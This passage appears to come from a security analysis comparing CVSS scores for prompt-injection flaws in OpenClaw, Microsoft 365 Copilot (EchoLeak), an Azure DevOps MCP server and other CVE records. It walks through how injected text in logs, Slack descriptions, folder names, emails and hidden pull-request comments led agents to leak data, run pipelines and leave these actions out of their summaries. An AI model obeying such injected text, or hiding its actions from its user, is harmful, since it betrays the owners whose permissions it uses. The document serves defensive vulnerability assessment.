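The 0.0 in the first row is based on the assumption that an odd line in a log does no harm by itself. Snyk's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs Affecting openclaw package* (2026) comes close to this view, describing the flaw as exploitable only if automation or an AI system later consumes the logs. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that NVD does not score vectors with no impact, because the CVE programme defines a vulnerability as something that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw with no impact would therefore not belong in the CVE list.

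The rating goes from Low in the second row to High in the third, skipping Medium, although the gateway's code is the same in both. Even the last row stays below Critical, because High attack complexity and Required user interaction hold exploitability at 1.62 out of a maximum of 3.89. Those two values reflect that the model may refuse and the user may never ask.

### Text in a Slack channel's description

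The flaw rated 3.7 is CVE-2026-24764. When an owner connected OpenClaw to Slack, the program could copy a channel's topic and description into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user message. GitHub's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026) warns that the model would treat this untrusted text as more trustworthy system input. Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw.

According to Slack's *Set a conversation topic or channel description*, any channel member with permission to post can edit the topic and description, which hold up to 250 characters. The attacker is therefore a colleague or somebody who has taken over a colleague's account, so the advisory sets privileges required to Low.

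OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives the values AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:R for the attack and S:U/C:L/I:L/A:N for its effects. Exploitability is 1.18 and impact is 2.51, for a total of 3.69, which rounds up to 3.7. But the advisory's title describes the flaw as "Remote Code Execution". Scorers usually rate remote code execution High for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which would raise this score to 7.1. OpenClaw's security programme page lists remote code execution as Critical, with a seven-day target for a fix, and defines Low as "Minor issues, defense in depth".

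The advisory's text is milder than its title. It states that a successful injection could lead to unintended tool use or expose data in deployments where the agent is allowed to use tools. An analyst who follows FIRST's configuration rule should assume that Slack is connected and the tools are on. How much an attacker could then do depends partly on whether the agent asks before it runs a command, and OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent on this point. According to the security guide, commands run without approval by default, which is a deliberate choice for a trusted single user. The security programme page instead describes a default that blocks commands missing from an approved list and asks the user.

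### Text in a directory name

The flaw rated 8.6 is CVE-2026-27001. OpenClaw put the path of the working folder into the model's system prompt. On some systems, a folder name can contain line breaks and invisible formatting characters. A line break in the name could end the line meant for the path, and the text after it would then look like another line of instructions. OpenClaw removes these characters as of version 2026.2.15.

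To use the flaw, an attacker has to get OpenClaw to run inside a folder with a hostile name, but GitHub's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) does not describe how. Somebody with an account on the machine could create the folder, or the owner might download a project that contains it and start the assistant there. According to the advisory, the agent might then behave differently, use its tools in ways the owner did not intend or reveal secrets, which is about as tentative as the account of the damage for Slack. The advisory reports no demonstration.

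The vector is nevertheless close to the worst that a local attack can receive. GitHub's *CVE-2026-27001* (2026) gives it in CVSS 4.0, with AV:L/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N for the attack, VC:H/VI:H/VA:H for harm to OpenClaw and SC:N/SI:N/SA:N for harm to other systems. This describes an attacker who meets no obstacle and takes full control of the vulnerable system. It is hard to believe that the attacker needs neither an account nor a user's help, because creating the folder directly requires some access to the machine, and if the owner downloads it, the owner has taken part.

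NIST also scored the flaw, using CVSS version 3.1, and set privileges required to Low, which lowered the score to 7.8. Keeping privileges required at None and setting user interaction to Required would also have produced 7.8, because Low privileges and Required interaction have the same weight in the formula, 0.62.

CISA also judged how much control an attacker would gain, as part of a separate decision scheme. It chose "total" for the directory name and, as Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24764* shows, "partial" for the Slack description. These ratings fit the gap between the two scores but may not be independent support for it. CISA recorded its decision on the directory flaw about 16 hours after the CVE record appeared, and it may have relied mainly on GitHub's description and vector.

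### Which differences the facts explain

| | Log | Slack | Directory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text that reaches the model | Two headers from a request | A channel's topic or description | The path of the working folder |
| Who can write it | Anyone who can connect to the gateway | Channel members who may post | Anyone who can name a folder and get OpenClaw to run in it |
| Room for text | About 14,800 characters | 250 characters in each field | Whatever the file system allows in a path |
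| When it reaches the model | When the agent reads the log | When OpenClaw includes the channel's details | When OpenClaw runs in that folder |
| Where it arrives | Among the data the agent is reading | System prompt | System prompt |
| Published score | 3.1 | 3.7 | 8.6 |

There is some reason to rank the log flaw last. A log entry may go unread for months, whereas the other two texts enter the prompt during ordinary work. Those two also arrive in the system prompt, where a model is more likely to obey them. A model reading the log is examining data, and Eye Security's agent recognised the attacker's text there.

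The 4.9-point gap between the directory flaw and the Slack flaw is much harder to explain from the facts. Both flaws put text into the same assistant's system prompt, and the predicted consequences in their advisories are almost the same. One difference is that the directory name could contain line breaks and so imitate the prompt's structure, which might make the attack more reliable. That could justify rating attack complexity Low for the directory flaw and High for the Slack flaw, but it does not show that the model would do more damage in one case than in the other once it obeyed the injected text.

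The CVSS version accounts for very little of the gap. GitHub's choices for the directory flaw score 8.4 under version 3.1 instead of 8.6. NIST's change to privileges required lowers the score to 7.8, and changing attack complexity to High, as in the Slack vector, lowers it to 7.0. The largest drop, from 7.0 to 3.6, comes from replacing the directory flaw's impact values with the Slack vector's Low, Low and None.

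Version 4.0 may have indirectly influenced the complexity rating, since its narrower metric leaves little room to account for a model's unpredictability. But NIST chose Low under version 3.1, which would have allowed High.

The next table shows the effect of these choices if one analyst scores all three flaws the same way. Each flaw keeps its own values for attack vector, privileges and user interaction, and those for the directory flaw come from NIST. All scores use CVSS version 3.1 with unchanged scope.

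| Flaw | Complexity High; C and I Low, A None | Complexity Low; C, I and A High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Slack | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Directory | 3.6 | 7.8 |

Both columns reverse the published order. The log flaw scores highest because a stranger can exploit it over a network without an account. This should not settle which flaw was the most dangerous, since CVSS 3.1 has no good way to record that the log text may never reach the model. The User Interaction metric records whether someone has to act but not how often they do, so a request that comes every morning gets the same value as one that comes once a year. The table does show that different assumptions about complexity and damage produced the wide gap between the two published Low ratings and the High one.

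### Was the low rating for the log right?

Nobody had shown that the log flaw caused harm. Eye Security tried with the full 14,800 characters available, but the agent reported the attack to its user. FIRST lets analysts count a consequence only if they are confident of it, and a failed test gives them little basis for confidence. The maintainers could also cite their security guide, under which they usually dismiss reports of prompt injection that does not get past an access rule, a sandbox or some other boundary.

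The low rating has some support from data on how often such attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The same competition is also evidence against relying on one refusal, because each model failed against some attacks. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that an attempt counted as a success only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The rates therefore leave out attacks that worked but left visible traces. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. Real attempts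 are not independent. A user who sees a warning may close the gateway, but a skilled attacker learns from failures. The OpenClaw page mentions published success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them.

On 3 February, two weeks before the log advisory, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer also showed that a web page could make OpenClaw act against its owner. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, describes how the page got OpenClaw's model to run a script without telling the user, and how the script then added lasting instructions to future system prompts. Because the attack used a web page, its success does not prove that text in a log would work. But it makes full misuse of the agent a foreseeable outcome, as FIRST's reasonable worst case requires.

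The maintainers' objection about boundaries is weaker for the log than for most prompt injections. By default, OpenClaw ignores direct messages from unknown senders until the owner approves the sender. The log gave unapproved strangers a way to get text to the model anyway.

The model's refusal may not belong in a base score, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes as a worst case in an "unmitigated environment". A model's resistance to injection works like a mitigation, and it varies between installations because each owner chooses the model. OpenClaw's security guide tells owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what it could then do. An analyst who made the same assumption would consider the agent's tools when choosing the damage values.

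The evidence favours 7.5 over 3.1. Eye Security's failed test is a good reason to rate complexity High, as the published vector already does. Using the same refusal to justify Low impact lowers the score twice for one reason, because the impact metrics describe what happens after an attack has succeeded. The maintainers also knew that their own agent could read the log and that owners could give it a shell. The case for 3.1 would be stronger if the agent could only write summaries, or if the log's reader were as unknown as the portal's. The 7.5 score doesn't depend on a separate flaw in the agent, though combining one with the log flaw could raise the score further.

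## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure DevOps: rating a flaw when the AI reader is known and when it is not

OpenClaw's maintainers knew that their own agent could read its log, but each owner chose the model and the tools. Microsoft had far more control over the AI reader in EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, because it built the assistant, ran it on its own servers and decided which kinds of data it could search. It has less control in Azure DevOps, where a flaw that researchers disclosed in July 2026 lets hostile text reach whichever coding agent a developer has connected. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3. The Azure DevOps flaw had no CVE number or score when the researchers published it.

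### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches this data for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. Anyone can send an employee an email, so the search may return a stranger's text alongside confidential documents.

The research group Aim Labs found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft and called the method an "LLM Scope Violation". SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* explains the term as untrusted outside text getting a model to access and leak confidential data.

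The attack begins with an email to an employee that contains instructions for the model, and the employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a routine question, the search adds the email to the model's input. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential data into a web address. The employee's browser automatically contacts that address, which sends the data to the attacker. A content security policy, which limits the outside sites a web page may contact, should prevent that last step. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists a bypass of this policy among the attack's techniques, along with prompt injection and automatic use of tools. It attributes the underlying flaw to Copilot's failure to keep trusted and untrusted material apart.

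The CVE record names Copilot, which read the text, but not the mail system that carried it. Log4Shell was recorded in the same way. Delivering messages from strangers is part of a mail system's job, but an assistant should not follow strangers' instructions.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and published the record on 11 June. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711*, a history of the record, shows that Microsoft marked the product as exclusively hosted, meaning it runs only on the provider's servers. Customers therefore had no update to install, and the score could not affect how quickly they patched.

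### Why EchoLeak has scores of 9.3 and 7.5

Microsoft's vector, which Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces, gives a base score of 9.3. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows a second vector that scores 7.5 and labels it "Primary", the label NVD normally uses for its own analysts' scores. The two vectors describe the attack in the same way, as a network attack of Low complexity that needs no account and no user interaction. They differ on the effects:

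| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Exploitability is 3.89 in both, so the version 3.1 formula gives:

```
Microsoft:
  ISS        = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22)                     = 0.657
  Impact     = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)^15 = 4.72
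  Base score = Roundup( 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) )                 = 9.3

NVD:
  ISS        = 0.56
  Impact     = 6.42 × 0.56                                     = 3.60
  Base score = Roundup( 3.60 + 3.89 )                          = 7.5
```

Changing only the scope in Microsoft's vector lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2. Changing integrity to None as well lowers it to 7.5. Scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8-point drop and integrity for the other 0.7, and the split is the same if the analyst changes integrity first.

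An analyst could reasonably score the scope as either Changed or Unchanged. Changed fits because the leaked data sits in mail and document services that have their own access rules, and Copilot reaches them only through a user's access. But Copilot and those services belong to one Microsoft suite and work under the same user's permissions, much like an application and its database, which FIRST usually treats as one security domain. Under version 4.0, the analyst would still have to decide whether the stolen mail counts as a loss to the vulnerable system or to a subsequent one.

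NVD's analysts may have lacked evidence of a crossed boundary. On another flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-21416, NVD replaced Changed with Unchanged, explaining "Unclear if Scope change occurs." If the analysts applied the same rule to EchoLeak, they chose Unchanged by default, not because of a finding about how Copilot works. The public description gave them little evidence. Its single sentence mentions only that an attacker could disclose information over a network, which would also explain why they recorded no harm to integrity. Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's output as a Low harm to integrity.

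Both vectors set User Interaction to None, but that value is doubtful. People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee never opens the email, but the employee does have to ask Copilot something. In the OpenClaw log flaw, the owner's request for debugging counted as Required interaction. The same reading would lower Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 8.2. The metric ignores how often a person acts, which weakens one defence of None, that people with an AI assistant ask it questions all day.

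Microsoft scored a later Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-26133, differently when it became public in March 2026. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026), instructions hidden in files or emails could alter Copilot's summaries and lead users into a phishing attack. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) gives Microsoft's score as 7.1. The base values match EchoLeak's except that user interaction is Required and scope is Unchanged, and each change lowers the score by 1.1 points.

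Requiring user interaction makes sense here, because the user has to act on the misleading summary. The change in scope is harder to justify, because the reader is the same, the text arrives by a similar route, and Microsoft again rated the loss of confidentiality High and the harm to integrity Low. Even a company that runs the reader and knows what it can access may not apply the scope metric consistently.

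### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, tracking work and running pipelines, the automated sequences that build and release software. Microsoft also supplies a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that connects Azure DevOps to AI agents. MCP is a standard for giving agents tools. With this server, an agent can read proposed code changes, run pipelines, open wiki pages and update work items.

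A developer proposes a code change in a pull request, which includes a description for the reviewer. The description may contain an HTML comment, which is text that a web page doesn't display. A human reviewer can't see the comment in the browser, but an agent that fetches the description through the MCP server receives it with the rest of the text.

Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security hid instructions in such a comment. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an account of the research by the security vendor Secure.com, a reviewer asked an agent to look at the pull request, and the agent approved the change and started a release pipeline in another project. It then opened a wiki page of production secrets and posted the contents as a comment where the attacker could read them. The hidden text also included an instruction to leave all this out of the agent's summary. Manifold confirmed the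 attack with Microsoft's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The attacker needed only permission to contribute to one project. The agent used the credentials of the reviewer, who is usually more senior and could open many projects. None of the agent's actions broke an access rule, because the reviewer was allowed to do all of them. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, also traces the danger to the agent's use of a developer's permissions.

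InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) reports that Farhan Shahnewaz, an AI and cloud solutions engineer at Microsoft, presents this inheritance of permissions as a safeguard because the assistant gets exactly the developer's permissions. This stops developers from using the agent to reach projects they aren't allowed to access, but it doesn't stop a less privileged colleague from using a developer's agent to reach projects that only the developer can access.

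### Microsoft's response and the missing safeguard

Microsoft's Security Response Center acknowledged the report and triaged it, according to *Invisible Ink*. By 22 July, the day after Manifold published, Microsoft had released no fix and assigned no CVE number, so the flaw had no published rating. On 5 August, Microsoft announced that a Microsoft-hosted version of the server was generally available. The announcement, *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026), promises "secure, contextual access" to projects and does not mention the flaw.

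Microsoft had already added a defence called spotlighting to the MCP server. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft applied it to the tools that return pipeline output and wiki pages but missed the tool that returns pull request descriptions. Microsoft had evidently accepted that text from Azure DevOps could mislead an agent, and that its own server should help prevent this.

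The MCP server is therefore the most natural product for a CVE record to name. Azure DevOps displays and returns comments as it should, and the agents come from several companies. Microsoft could fix the server once for all of them, as Apache did with Log4j. The fix would be weaker than Apache's, though, because a model may still ignore the markers.

A CVE number would also be more useful here than it was for EchoLeak, because some teams run the MCP server on their own machines and would have to install a new version. In August, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Cursor could connect only to the local server, because Microsoft's login system did not yet support the way these clients register. Manifold's test with Claude Code therefore almost certainly used software that customers have to update themselves.

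Microsoft does issue CVE numbers for related products. STAR Labs' *Azure MCP Server* (2026) lists a CVE for a flaw in a different Microsoft MCP server that let an attacker with an account make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft scored that flaw 8.8. Microsoft also scored a 2026 information disclosure flaw in Azure DevOps 10.0, according to the record that GCVE republishes, even though the flaw affected only the hosted service.

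### What the score would depend on

An analyst who wanted to score the hidden comment could settle most of the attack metrics from Manifold's test. The attack goes over a network and requires a contributor's account, so privileges required is Low. Attack complexity is arguably Low too, since both agents followed the instructions. User interaction is Required if a reviewer starts the agent. The damage depends on the agent. These scores come from the version 3.1 formula with changed scope and no loss of availability:

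| Connected agent | User interaction | Damage | Base score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can only summarise the pull request | Required | I: Low | 4.1 |
| Can also approve changes, but only in this project | Required | I: High | 6.8 |
| Can also read secrets and run pipelines in other projects | Required | C, I: High | 8.7 |
| The same agent, started automatically for every pull request | None | C, I: High | 9.6 |

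The second row assumes that an approval could let harmful code into the product without human review. *Invisible Ink* recommends a similar arrangement, with credentials limited to the project under review and no tools for running pipelines or reading wikis. It also recommends removing the tool for posting comments, because an agent that can read secrets can use it to leak them. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Copilot also had all three in EchoLeak.

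The last row is plausible because teams are beginning to use review bots that start automatically when someone opens a pull request. A customer who automates reviews this way can raise the flaw's score from 8.7 to 9.6 without any change to Microsoft's software.

Microsoft knows more about these agents than the portal's vendor knows about the AI systems that read its log. The hosted server initially accepted only a short list of Microsoft clients, including GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code and agents built in Copilot Studio. But Microsoft can't determine from that list which projects a developer can open, which tools the developer has enabled, or whether a person reads the results.

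### What Microsoft and Google accept as an AI vulnerability

Microsoft also rates flaws with verbal classes of its own, separately from CVSS. It introduced a set for AI in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), more than a year before MCP existed. In the version current in June 2026, Microsoft counts prompt injection as a vulnerability when the injected instructions lead to "a specific security impact". The severity then depends mainly on what the attacker gains and whether a user has to help:

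| Result of the injection | User interaction | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on another user's behalf | None | Critical |
| The same | Some, such as one or more clicks | Important |

Microsoft treats these classes as guidelines and also considers how easy the attack is. EchoLeak fits the Critical class if an ordinary question to Copilot doesn't count as interaction. The 2026 Copilot flaw, which requires the user to act, was rated Important.

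Under Microsoft's rules, extracting a service's system prompt is not a vulnerability. Microsoft handles harmful or false output separately as a content issue, which it may investigate but doesn't rate for severity. For attacks that use a model to infer information about its training data or other users' inputs, the severity rating depends on how confidential the data is. Extracting another user's input, for example, is Important if the input is confidential, but Low if it is general or public. Microsoft can apply that rule to services whose data it has classified, but it would have trouble applying it to a customer's wiki that an agent happens to open.

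Manifold's result seems to meet the description of an Important flaw, since the agent took privileged actions for the attacker after a reviewer asked for help. If a bot started the review, the same result would be Critical. But Microsoft wrote the classification for "our AI systems", and it has no rule for text in a Microsoft product that misleads another company's agent. Copilot CLI is a Microsoft product, so the test with that agent fits the rules more easily than the test with Claude Code. The MCP server contains no model, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would call it an AI system. Microsoft may classify anything the rules don't cover at its discretion.

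Google's bounty programme for AI products similarly distinguishes prompt injection itself from the harm it causes. A flaw like EchoLeak in a Google assistant would qualify because it leaks sensitive information.

Google has rejected reports of CSV injection. By the same reasoning, if someone else's agent obeyed hidden text in a Google document, Google might refer the report to the agent's maker. That would be less reasonable than rejecting the CSV reports, because an agent can't recognise a hostile sentence as reliably as Excel recognises a formula.

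### Whether knowing the reader explains the difference

Microsoft knew that Copilot could search a user's mail and files, which helped it choose the damage values for EchoLeak. It could rate the loss of confidentiality High based on what its own service could do. For the hidden comment in Azure DevOps, Microsoft would have had to assume which agent would read it, and the possible scores range from 4.1 to 9.6 depending on that assumption.

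But that uncertainty is a poor explanation for why the flaw has no rating. Manifold had shown the full attack on Copilot CLI, a client Microsoft supports, and FIRST's worst-case rule would have let Microsoft score that setup. The score would have been 8.7 even without considering other companies' agents.

The timing may explain more. Microsoft reserved EchoLeak's CVE number on 9 April 2025 and published the record two months later, after fixing the flaw. Manifold disclosed the Azure DevOps flaw before there was a fix, so the lack of a CVE number a day later doesn't show that Microsoft had decided against assigning one.

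Microsoft's view of who is responsible may also matter. Microsoft assigns CVE numbers for its own products, so it can decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability. Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* describes such a dispute, though it involved no AI. A researcher named O'Leary said that a user with limited rights could get Azure's backup service to act with more authority than the user had. This is known as a confused deputy, and the reviewer's agent in Azure DevOps is another example. Microsoft replied that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability, and it issued no CVE number or score. Microsoft knew exactly which program was acting and what it could do, because both the backup service and the systems it reached were its own. So even when the second program is known, a flaw may go unrated if the vendor regards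 what the program did as permitted.

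## Prompt-injection records in the CVE list, compared

By November 2026 the CVE list contained enough prompt-injection records to check whether the OpenClaw and Copilot scores are typical of how CNAs rate such flaws. Many of these records are labeled CWE-1427. Very few of their vectors show harm to a second system, and one CNA rated two similar flaws more than five points apart.

### What CWE-1427 covers

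The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. CNAs usually add one or more CWE numbers to a CVE record. CWE-1427 entered the catalogue in November 2024 as a type of command injection. A product has this weakness if it builds a model's prompt from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the data from the developer's instructions.

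MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes the consequences of prompt injection as "entirely contextual, depending on the system that the model is integrated into". A model that can only write text might produce offensive output, but if a code interpreter runs what the model writes, the attacker may be able to execute code.

The entry also has a mapping note, under which people who assign CWE numbers should check that the fault is in how the product builds its prompt. If the product used third-party text that it should never have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", another weakness might be the root cause. This is hard to reconcile with the entry's description, which lists outside sources such as Wikipedia as one way for hostile text to get in. CNAs seem to have largely ignored the note, since two of the records have "Indirect Prompt Injection" in their titles.

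The definition of CWE-1427 excludes more flaws than the note does. The customer portal only writes a log and builds no prompts, so its flaw would not qualify. Snyk filed the closest real case, OpenClaw's log flaw, as a failure to clean log output. CWE-1427 records therefore mostly list systems that read the data, and products that only pass it on, like the portal, are largely missing.

Some flaws in the AI systems that read the data are missing too. MITRE's *CVE-2026-56696* (2026) describes how outsiders could write text into project files that the agent software OpenHarness later copied into its system prompt. The CNA, the security company VulnCheck, filed this under missing authorisation, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-56696* (2026) scores it 5.3. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-55743*, a hostile email or document could get the desktop agent OpenHuman to run commands through a gap in its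 list of permitted commands. The CNA filed it under operating-system command injection, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55743* (2026) scores it 9.6, with changed scope.

### Twenty-five records

CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* counted 29 records with the CWE-1427 label in mid-November 2026. A month earlier, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* had counted 19. Both counts are so small that a few careless entries can distort any percentage based on them.

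CIRCL's page shows only the ten newest records in full. The October list adds eight, and an older version of GCVE's list adds six. OSV's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-18733* give the two scores for one more flaw, in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. This brings the total to 25 records with known vectors.

In the table, "No" under harm to another system means that the version 4.0 vector has None for every subsequent-system value, the 3.1 vector has Unchanged scope, or both. CISA's technical impact label is its judgement, under the SSVC decision scheme, of how much control an attacker gains.

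| Product and record | Carrier or source of the text | Reader | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 | Harm to another system | CISA's technical impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context7, CVE-2026-75130 | Context7's documentation server | Connected coding agents | 6.4 | 9.0 | Yes: SC, SI, SA High; scope Changed | Total |
| Vikunja veans, CVE-2026-123498 | Project titles and tasks | A developer's coding agent | 2.1 | 3.7 | No | Partial |
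| nnU-Net, CVE-2026-44246 | GitHub issues | A Claude agent that sorts issues | – | 7.2 | Yes: scope Changed | Partial |
| Lavish, CVE-2026-102344 | Lavish's local server | An agent connected to the editor | – | 8.1 | No | Total |
| Vibe-Trading, CVE-2026-114107 | Documents and web pages | Its own agent | 8.7 | 8.8 | No | Total |
| LangAlpha, CVE-2026-109440 | Web pages | Its own agent | 8.7 | 8.8 | No | Total |
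| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | Web pages and torrent data | Its own agent | 8.7 | 8.8 | No | – |
| Strands, Python tool, CVE-2026-78379 | A crafted prompt | Agents that use the tool | 9.2 | 8.1 | No | Total |
| Strands, shell tool, CVE-2026-18733 | A crafted prompt | Agents that use the tool | 7.5 | 8.8 | No | – |
| Strands, environment tool, CVE-2026-115415 | A crafted prompt | Agents that use the tool | 5.9 | 6.5 | No | Partial |
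| DeepSeek-Reasonix, CVE-2026-123653 | Project files | Its own agent | 5.3 | 6.3 | No | Partial |
| GitLab, CVE-2026-96893 | Content from another GitLab user | GitLab's agent | – | 7.3 | No | Total |
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Not stated | GitLab's AI features | – | 6.4 | No | Total |
| Eclipse Theia, CVE-2026-44688 | File and directory names | Its own agent | 8.4 | – | No | Total |
| Eclipse Theia, CVE-2026-46580 | Prompt templates in a project | Its own agent | 8.4 | – | No | Total |
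| Windsurf, CVE-2025-36730 | File names | Its own agent | 4.6 | – | No | Partial |
| Salesforce, code injection, CVE-2025-10875 and CVE-2025-64320 | Not stated | Salesforce's coding tools | – | 6.5 each | No | Total |
| Salesforce, configuration files, CVE-2025-64318 and CVE-2025-64321 | Not stated | Salesforce's coding tools | – | 5.3 each | No | Partial |
| REMS, CVE-2026-126767 | The attacker's own chat message | Its own assistant | 5.3 | 4.3 | No | Partial |
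| Edge for iOS, CVE-2026-70331 | Not stated | The browser's AI features | – | 5.4 | No | Partial |
| HCL AION, CVE-2026-21832 | Not stated | Its own model | – | 4.3 | No | Partial |
| MCP Calculate Server, CVE-2026-44717 | A mathematical expression | The calculation server | – | 9.8 | No | Total |
| Johnson Controls EasyIO Neo, CVE-2026-106020 | None described | None described | 8.6 | – | Yes: SC, SI, SA High | Total |

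Some of these flaws have little in common with the portal's. In REMS, a logged-in user types an instruction into the chat and gets back the hidden system prompt. Microsoft would not count this as a vulnerability. Lavish's score of 8.1 is probably due more to a second flaw, which let any website read files from the user's machine, than to the text an attacker could send to the agent.

### Why so few vectors show harm elsewhere

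Three of the 25 records have a vector that includes harm to another system, but one of them, the Johnson Controls record, is almost certainly mislabelled. It describes search order hijacking, in which a program loads an attacker's file because it looks in the wrong place first. It mentions a model only in the name of the weakness. The catalogue's entry for search order hijacking is CWE-427, so the record's label, CWE-1427, is probably a typing error.

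That leaves two of the 24, Context7 and nnU-Net. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists two more CWE-1427 flaws, both in OpenHuman, and describes both as having changed scope. In one, text sent to a user's Gmail, Slack or Notion account could get a background agent to forward email or post messages without asking the user. Adding these two flaws brings the count to four out of 26.

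The main reason is probably that the vulnerable product in most records is the one whose agent reads the injected text. When Vibe-Trading's agent follows an instruction on a web page, for example, Vibe-Trading is the vulnerable system, so damage to its agent counts as damage to that system. Only four of the 24 records clearly concern a product that passes text to an outside agent: Context7, Vikunja, nnU-Net and Lavish. The vectors for two of those four include harm to another system, and none of the other 20 vectors do.

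FIRST's Spring4Shell example suggests that Vibe-Trading's agent does not harm a separate system when it runs shell commands on its host computer, though one could argue that it does. The commands run with permissions that Vibe-Trading already had, so the attacker crosses no boundary between two security authorities. The same reasoning applies to GitLab, where an attacker could cause commands to run as another user, because GitLab itself decides what both users may do.

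The argument is much weaker for OpenHuman, whose agent uses accounts at Google, Slack and Notion. Those companies set their own access rules, so changed scope is the better choice there. The Strands environment tool falls in between. An attacker could read cloud credentials from the agent's machine, and Amazon recorded only a High loss of confidentiality on that machine. This follows FIRST's example of the stolen password.

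The nnU-Net record shows that scoring is easier when the reader is known. nnU-Net is a program for analysing medical images, and its developers used a Claude agent to sort issues opened on GitHub. A stranger's issue went straight into the agent's prompt. The project's workflow file specified which agent ran and allowed it to comment on the issue and relabel it. GitHub, the CNA, could therefore choose Changed scope and Low harm to confidentiality and integrity without guessing how anyone had set up the agent.

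### Vikunja and Vibe-Trading

VulnCheck scored both of these flaws, and in both descriptions an attacker may get an agent to run commands. Vikunja is a task manager, and its veans component gives project information to a coding agent. Anyone with write access to a project could put instructions in its title or tasks. At the start of a session, veans copied this text unchanged into the instructions the agent treats as authoritative. According to the record, the agent might then change the developer's copy of the code or run commands.

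Vibe-Trading is a financial trading agent. An attacker could plant instructions in a web page or document, and two of the agent's tools would pass the model's resulting commands to a shell without requiring approval or checking them against a list of permitted commands. The commands ran as root, the account with full control of the system. According to vuln.today, this was because the supplied container never switched to an ordinary account.

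| Metric in version 3.1 | Vikunja | Vibe-Trading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | High | Low |
| Privileges required | Low | None |
| User interaction | Required | Required |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Low | High |
| Integrity | Low | High |
| Availability | None | High |
| Base score | 3.7 | 8.8 |

Vikunja and OpenClaw's Slack flaw have the same vector. Replacing Vikunja's damage values with Vibe-Trading's raises its score from 3.7 to 7.1. Lowering the attack complexity then raises it to 8.0, and removing the need for an account raises it to 8.8. The damage values therefore contribute 3.4 points of the 5.1-point increase.

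The difference in privileges is fair, because Vikunja's attacker must be a project member while Vibe-Trading's can be anyone with a web page. The difference in complexity is not fair, because Vikunja's text reached the model automatically and in a position of authority, which should make the attack at least as reliable as Vibe-Trading's. VulnCheck may have rated Vikunja's complexity High because a model can refuse, but Vibe-Trading's model can refuse too. VulnCheck also chose High complexity in CVSS 4.0, although the record mentions no security measure for the attacker to get around.

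Different damage values are easier to justify. Vibe-Trading's tools were part of the product, so an analyst could see that the model was able to run shell commands without any check. Vikunja's record refers to "the coding agent" without naming one, which suggests that developers supply their own. Some coding agents ask before they run a command, and an analyst picturing one of those might reasonably choose Low. But a coding agent that runs commands without asking is well within FIRST's reasonable worst case.

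VulnCheck may not have considered any of this. CIRCL credits it with 8,311 records in 180 days, or about 46 a day. Both records cite the maintainers' own advisories, so the ratings may have come from two groups of maintainers who judge severity differently.

### The opposite choice for Context7

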